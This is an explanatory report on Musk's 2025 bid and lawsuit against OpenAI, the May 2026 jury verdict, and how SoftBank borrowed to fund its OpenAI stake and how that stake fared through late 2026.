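The 37% figure is only a rough guide to what the nonprofit's claims were worth, because it divides the Musk group's offer for control by a valuation based on minority stakes such as SoftBank's. Buyers normally pay extra for control, which lets them choose the directors, change the strategy or merge the company with their own. Control of OpenAI might also have been worth more to Musk than to most buyers, because he owned a competitor. The figure therefore makes the nonprofit's share of the business look too big.

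On the other hand, OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, so it was reasonable to ask what that control was worth. The comparison became much weaker in May, when OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would give up only its claim on profits above the caps, a narrower set of assets than Musk had offered to buy.

The nonprofit eventually received 26% of the company, which would have been worth $78 billion at the $300 billion valuation. That is far more than the press had reported in January, but less than Musk's offer. Musk's bid and the attorneys general may both have helped push the figure up, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

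### Was the bid a sham?

On April 9, 2025, nine days after SoftBank signed, OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI. It accused them of unfair competition and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. According to OpenAI, the bid was a sham designed to disrupt its fundraising and restructuring. Its lawyers gave several reasons:

- The letter contained no evidence that the buyers had the money.
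- None of the buyers had examined OpenAI's business in detail, and OpenAI had never given them the financial projections on which they said they had based the price.
- The price was a joke. OpenAI's lawyers traced the number to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*.
- Ron Baron, one of the backers, told CNBC that he had committed only $5 million, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

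The missing financing and research are the strongest of these points, since serious buyers usually have both before they offer nearly $100 billion. But a letter of intent comes early in a purchase, and buyers often do the detailed research afterwards. A joke in the price also doesn't prove that the offer wasn't serious.

Musk's lawyers said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, according to an Axios headline that OpenAI cited. The offer suggests that Musk cared more about stopping the restructuring than about buying the assets. It also fits his stated position that the assets belonged with a charity and that any buyer should pay full price for them. Either way, OpenAI's restructuring would have become slower or more expensive.

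The bid also seemed inconsistent with Musk's lawsuit, because he was asking a judge to prevent the transfer of OpenAI's assets while offering to buy all of them. His lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction. Gonzalez Rogers did not need the letter to reach her decision, but she noted in her March order that it undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

Musk then asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, and she refused on August 12, 2025. Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reported that he would have to face accusations of a "years-long harassment campaign". According to Mealey's' *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025), she found that Musk's publicity for the bid was too far removed from the courtroom to be covered by the litigation privilege, which protects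 what people say as part of a court case. Swift's *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (2025) reported that she dismissed Musk's racketeering claims in the same ruling. She allowed OpenAI's accusations to proceed but did not decide whether the bid was a sham.

There is little sign that the bid hurt the fundraising. SoftBank signed seven weeks after Musk's offer, for the amount and at the valuation it had been discussing in January. The most concrete losses OpenAI described were advisers' fees and staff time. Its lawyers wrote that the bid had made relationships with investors "more costly and burdensome" and "may ultimately raise" the cost of capital, but they gave no figure. They also accused Musk of privately urging investors to stay out of Stargate.

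### What Musk asked for at trial

The lawsuit could no longer stop SoftBank's payment once the trial began, but it could still affect what SoftBank had bought. In January 2026 Musk asked for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, acknowledged that this would transfer part of the nonprofit's economic interest to Musk. SoftBank would have kept its shares but shared ownership with a hostile competitor.

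On April 7, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands. He now wanted the money, which press accounts put at up to $150 billion, to go to the nonprofit. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the October 2025 recapitalization, and keep authority over OpenAI's future product releases, fundraising and corporate transactions. OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" and argued that Musk had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf and that the court would be taking over the job of the attorneys general.

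Undoing the recapitalization would have been the most serious of these for SoftBank, because its rights had become shares only through it. A reversal could have turned the shares back into claims with capped profits, or required the judge to devise another arrangement. SoftBank had not announced any right to a refund if a court reversed the recapitalization after SoftBank had paid. Court supervision of future fundraising might also have delayed a stock market listing, SoftBank's most obvious way to sell its shares.

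The trial was largely about Microsoft's money. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes three weeks of argument over the founders' early promises, the creation of the for-profit and Microsoft's $13 billion investment. Musk's lawyers had told the judge in March that they would mention the October 2025 recapitalization, but not in much detail. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*, Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims and the related claim against Microsoft.

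### The verdict and the appeal

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years and he had filed in August 2024, so his claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. That account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that the capped-profit structure was still in place, or with SoftBank's decision to make its money depend on changing that structure.

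The verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day. At a separate hearing on remedies, Wazzan had testified for an hour and traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk announced that the jury had finished.

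The jury did not decide whether the recapitalization was lawful or whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a question Gonzalez Rogers had called a toss-up 14 months earlier. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it a "substantive" decision and said Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The Decoder (2026) reported. Such appeals often take a year or more. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, noted that Gonzalez Rogers expected him to struggle because the jury's finding on when the time limit ran out was factual, and appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. If Musk won the appeal, the case would probably return to Oakland for a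 decision on the merits, and he could again ask the court to undo the recapitalization.

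## How did SoftBank raise the money, and how has the investment fared?

SoftBank borrowed the money for its April 2025 payment. It funded the much larger December payment by selling some shares, borrowing against others and issuing bonds. By March 2026, its OpenAI stake was worth, on paper, more than twice what it had cost. SoftBank's own shares then lost more than half their value between June and November, as investors turned against AI companies and companies that had borrowed to invest in them.

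### The two payments

At the first closing on April 15, 2025, co-investors provided only $1.5 billion of the $10 billion. SoftBank borrowed the other $8.5 billion from Mizuho and other banks through a bridge loan. According to SoftBank Group's *Q2 FY2025 Earnings Results* (2025), it later transferred another $1 billion of the investment to co-investors and repaid $1 billion of the loan. The transfer reduced its own contribution to the planned $7.5 billion.

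SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on December 26. Co-investors put in $11 billion over the two closings, $1 billion more than first planned, which brought the final total to $41 billion, according to SoftBank. SoftBank's 11% stake also includes $2.2 billion it invested before the March deal and about $2.5 billion it invested separately in August and October 2025. By the end of the year, it had spent $34.6 billion on OpenAI.

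### Where the $22.5 billion came from

At the end of September 2025, SoftBank had about $29 billion in cash and unused borrowing capacity. Its own rules require it to keep enough cash to repay all bonds due in the next two years, which then came to about $12 billion. That left roughly $17 billion, too little for the second closing.

SoftBank raised another $15 billion or so in October and early November. It sold its Nvidia shares, issued bonds abroad and arranged to borrow more against its shares in Arm, the British chip designer it controls. With that money it could make its October and December investments in OpenAI and still have about $20 billion left. (This is a rough sum that leaves out interest, taxes and other spending.)

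| Source of money | Amount | Date in 2025 | Purpose SoftBank gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge loan, first part | $8.5 billion | April | OpenAI, first closing |
| Sale of T-Mobile shares | $9.2 billion | April to September | Growth investments |
| Deutsche Telekom shares | $2.4 billion | April to September | Growth investments |
| Bonds, including hybrids | $12.6 billion | April to October | Growth investments and refinancing |
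| Sale of all Nvidia shares | $5.8 billion | October | Partly OpenAI |
| Larger margin loan on Arm shares | $6.5 billion | November | Growth investments |
| Bridge loan, second part | $6.5 billion | Drawn by December | Purchase of Ampere |

SoftBank used more than half of the bond money to replace older bonds, so less than half was available for new spending. (Hybrids are bonds that SoftBank counts as half debt and half equity.) In October, SoftBank Group also gave Deutsche Telekom an option to buy 10 million of SoftBank's remaining T-Mobile shares, which would bring in more cash if Deutsche Telekom used it.

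Only the April loan can be matched in full to the OpenAI investment. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reported that SoftBank planned to put some of the Nvidia proceeds into OpenAI, but did not give an amount. SoftBank described most of the other money it raised as funding for its growth investments in general. Those included the chip designer Ampere, for $6.5 billion, and the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB, for $5.4 billion. SoftBank also spent $2 billion on Intel shares and $3.8 billion on the last installments for Arm shares it had bought from one of its own funds. The proceeds from its T-Mobile shares, for example, cannot be traced to OpenAI or any other particular investment.

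In February 2026, the trade publication IFR reported that SoftBank had borrowed heavily between October and December, which enabled it to invest in OpenAI. It had obtained $9.1 billion in new margin loans, sold $6.1 billion of bonds and drawn a $6.5 billion bridge loan. The bridge loan was probably for buying Ampere instead, because SoftBank had arranged a loan of exactly that size for that purchase.

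### Gains on shares SoftBank had not yet bought

SoftBank reported a $14.6 billion gain on OpenAI for April to September 2025, and more than half of that gain came from shares it did not yet own. The March agreement gave SoftBank the right to invest $22.5 billion in December at the $260 billion pre-money valuation. SoftBank recorded this right as a forward contract, an agreement to buy something later at a price fixed now. If the market price rises, the contract gains value.

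By October OpenAI's valuation had reached $500 billion. Suppose that $22.5 billion buys 7.5% of the company at the $300 billion post-money valuation. At $500 billion, the same 7.5% is worth $37.5 billion, so the right to buy it for $22.5 billion is worth $15 billion before SoftBank has paid anything. (The example assumes that OpenAI issues no other shares.)

SoftBank recorded a smaller gain on the contract, $8.0 billion. This may be because OpenAI hadn't completed its recapitalization by the end of September, and SoftBank's right to invest the full amount depended on it. SoftBank recorded another $6.6 billion gain on the stake it already held.

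Together these gains came to ¥2.16 trillion, 55% of SoftBank's investment gains in the period, and helped it to a record first-half profit. This was SoftBank's usual accounting, since it revalues its OpenAI holding every quarter and counts any change as profit or loss. But the gains brought in no cash, and SoftBank still had to find the $22.5 billion.

SoftBank's gains on OpenAI kept growing. Jiji Press (2026) reported a gain of ¥2.8 trillion for the nine months to December 2025. At the end of March 2026, the stake was worth $79.6 billion, $45 billion more than it had cost, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI accounted for almost all of the Vision Funds' profit in the fiscal year ending that month.

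### Another $30 billion

SoftBank had already committed another $30 billion to OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), dated February 27. SoftBank was to pay in three equal installments on April 1, July 1 and October 1. This time OpenAI had to meet only "customary closing conditions".

In March 2025, $30 billion was enough to buy a tenth of OpenAI. Eleven months later, the 2026 round valued the company at $852 billion post-money, so the same sum bought about 3.5%. New shares issued to other investors also diluted SoftBank's existing holding. After the last payment, SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion and owned about 13%, only two percentage points more than before the round.

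To pay for this, SoftBank again started with short-term debt. It arranged an unsecured loan facility of up to $40 billion from JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks, due March 25, 2027 (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It borrowed $10 billion for the April payment (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and another $10 billion for the July payment (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026).

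SoftBank Group paid high interest to replace those loans with longer-term debt. In April it sold notes, partly to pay down the bridge loan. The four-year euro notes carried 6.375% interest and the eight-year euro notes 7.375%. The rating agency S&P rated them BB+, one step below investment grade.

SoftBank drew $30 billion from the facility in total. In *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026), SoftBank Group said it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on September 15, about six months early. It did not say where the money would come from, but by then it had found a new way to borrow, using its OpenAI shares as collateral.

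Talks over a loan backed by SoftBank's OpenAI shares had stalled earlier in the year. Lenders normally prefer shares they can price every day and sell quickly, which they can't do with OpenAI's. SoftBank eventually borrowed $10 billion against the shares in August for general corporate purposes, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026), which summarizes SoftBank's results for the six months to September. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, repeated a Bloomberg report that SoftBank had sought $10 billion and secured a loan of $11.87 billion. The two accounts may describe the same loan at different stages, or two separate loans.

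EconoTimes also reports that SoftBank paid the October installment with the proceeds of foreign-currency notes. SoftBank had therefore removed the March 2027 deadline at least partly by taking on other debt. This gave it more time to repay, but some of its creditors now had a claim on its OpenAI shares.

SoftBank valued its stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September 2026, against a cost of $54.6 billion. The $45 billion gain was the same as in March, so the stake's value had risen over those six months only because SoftBank had invested another $20 billion. In 2026, investors also discussed a $1.25 trillion valuation for OpenAI. At that price, a 13% stake would be worth a little over $160 billion, about $50 billion more than SoftBank's September figure plus the October payment.

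### Is the debt under control?

SoftBank usually responds to worries about its borrowing by citing its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which compares adjusted net debt with the value of its holdings. It aims to keep LTV below 25% in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency. In September 2025 LTV was 16.5%, with ¥6.56 trillion of net debt against ¥39.87 trillion of holdings. It rose to 20.6% after the December payment, according to AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*, a summary of SoftBank's results briefing. SoftBank said in February 2026 that the extra $30 billion would not change its LTV limits.

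SoftBank's LTV is a useful ratio, but SoftBank calculates it after subtracting margin loans from both its debt and its holdings. On the September figures, issuing ¥1 trillion of ordinary bonds to buy OpenAI shares would raise the LTV from 16.5% to 18.5%. Borrowing the same amount against Arm shares to make the purchase would leave it at 16.5%, although SoftBank would owe just as much.

The two are treated differently because SoftBank describes this borrowing as "non-recourse", meaning that if a loan defaults, the lenders can take the pledged shares but cannot pursue the parent company for the rest. But those shares are a large part of what SoftBank owns, so losing them would still matter to its shareholders. Without the adjustments for margin loans and hybrids, SoftBank's September ratio would have been about 22%, still under 25% but with much less room.

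The Arm loan looked fairly safe. By February 2026, according to iTiger's *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet*, SoftBank had borrowed $20 billion against its $115 billion stake in Arm and $8 billion against its shares in SoftBank Corp., its Japanese telecom business. Arm's share price would have to fall by more than 80% before the loan exceeded the value of the whole stake. Lenders can demand more collateral well before that point, but the terms that would let them do so are not public.

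The Vision Funds' investments have also become concentrated in OpenAI, which made up about 4% of their value in March 2025 and about 54% a year later, based on the fund total in SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026). SoftBank had also sold much of what might have balanced that exposure, including shares in T-Mobile and Deutsche Telekom, large phone companies whose fortunes have little to do with OpenAI's. Arm's share price, by contrast, depends heavily on demand for AI chips. If investors lose faith in AI, SoftBank's main holdings and the collateral for its loans are likely to lose value together.

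The same accounts show that the SoftBank group's interest-bearing debt rose from ¥18.0 trillion to ¥24.7 trillion in the year to March 2026, and its finance costs from ¥582 billion to ¥772 billion. Not all of the increase was for OpenAI, since the totals include the debts of the telecom business and other subsidiaries.

Credit analysts disagreed widely about SoftBank even before the second closing. In November 2025 the Japan Credit Rating Agency rated it A, comfortably investment grade and five steps above S&P's BB+. But the Japanese agency was watching the same risk, and its *SoftBank Group Announces Follow-on Investment in OpenAI* (2026) warned that the agency would monitor OpenAI's business closely. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) pointed to SoftBank's growing reliance on a company that faced stronger competition from Anthropic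 and Google. In *SoftBank’s debt-fuelled AI bet faces its reckoning at earnings*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that by August the question was how Son would pay for tens of billions of dollars in AI commitments while older debts came due.

SoftBank's cash gave some support to that concern. It fell from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion between April and June 2026, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*, as SoftBank repaid bonds and made new investments. The loans and notes of the following months therefore kept SoftBank supplied with cash as well as replacing the bridge facility.

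### The fall in SoftBank's shares

Shareholders liked the investment for most of this period. OpenAI was not listed, and SoftBank was one of the few companies through which ordinary investors could own part of it. SoftBank's shares rose 92% in 2025 and peaked in June 2026.

On November 10, 2026, SoftBank reported a net loss of ¥1.115 trillion, or about $7 billion, for July to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) traced $3.7 billion of losses to power equipment that SoftBank had ordered for American data centers. Some other investments, such as the online retailer Coupang, had also lost value. SoftBank had just finished paying OpenAI $30 billion, but Goto, its finance chief, said this was no time to invest aggressively. Analysts at the bank Macquarie thought SoftBank's many AI holdings had made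 it more sensitive to the sell-off, though they still considered its balance sheet resilient.

On November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, SoftBank's shares fell 14.48%, their worst day since 2024. Days earlier, Son had admitted that he regretted not investing in Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank Loses 14.5% In Worst Day Since 2024* (2026). SoftBank's shares fell another 15% on November 25, to ¥2,692, according to Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026). They had closed at about ¥5,560 on November 10, 2025, adjusted for a later share split.

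The fall in SoftBank's shares is limited evidence about OpenAI, because chip companies across Asia dropped by similar amounts on November 25 and Arm had declined the night before. SoftBank's shareholders may also have been marking down OpenAI before anyone had set a new price for it, since a private company's valuation can stay unchanged for months while the market moves.

News came on December 4 that OpenAI's revenue was running about 20% below plan and had barely grown since the end of September, according to *Softbank-Aktie* (2026). *OpenAI-Schock* (Schlegel, 2026) reported that SoftBank's shares fell sharply again. If OpenAI next raises money at a lower price, SoftBank will have to write down its stake, its loan-to-value ratio will rise, and the lenders who accepted OpenAI shares as collateral may ask for more collateral.
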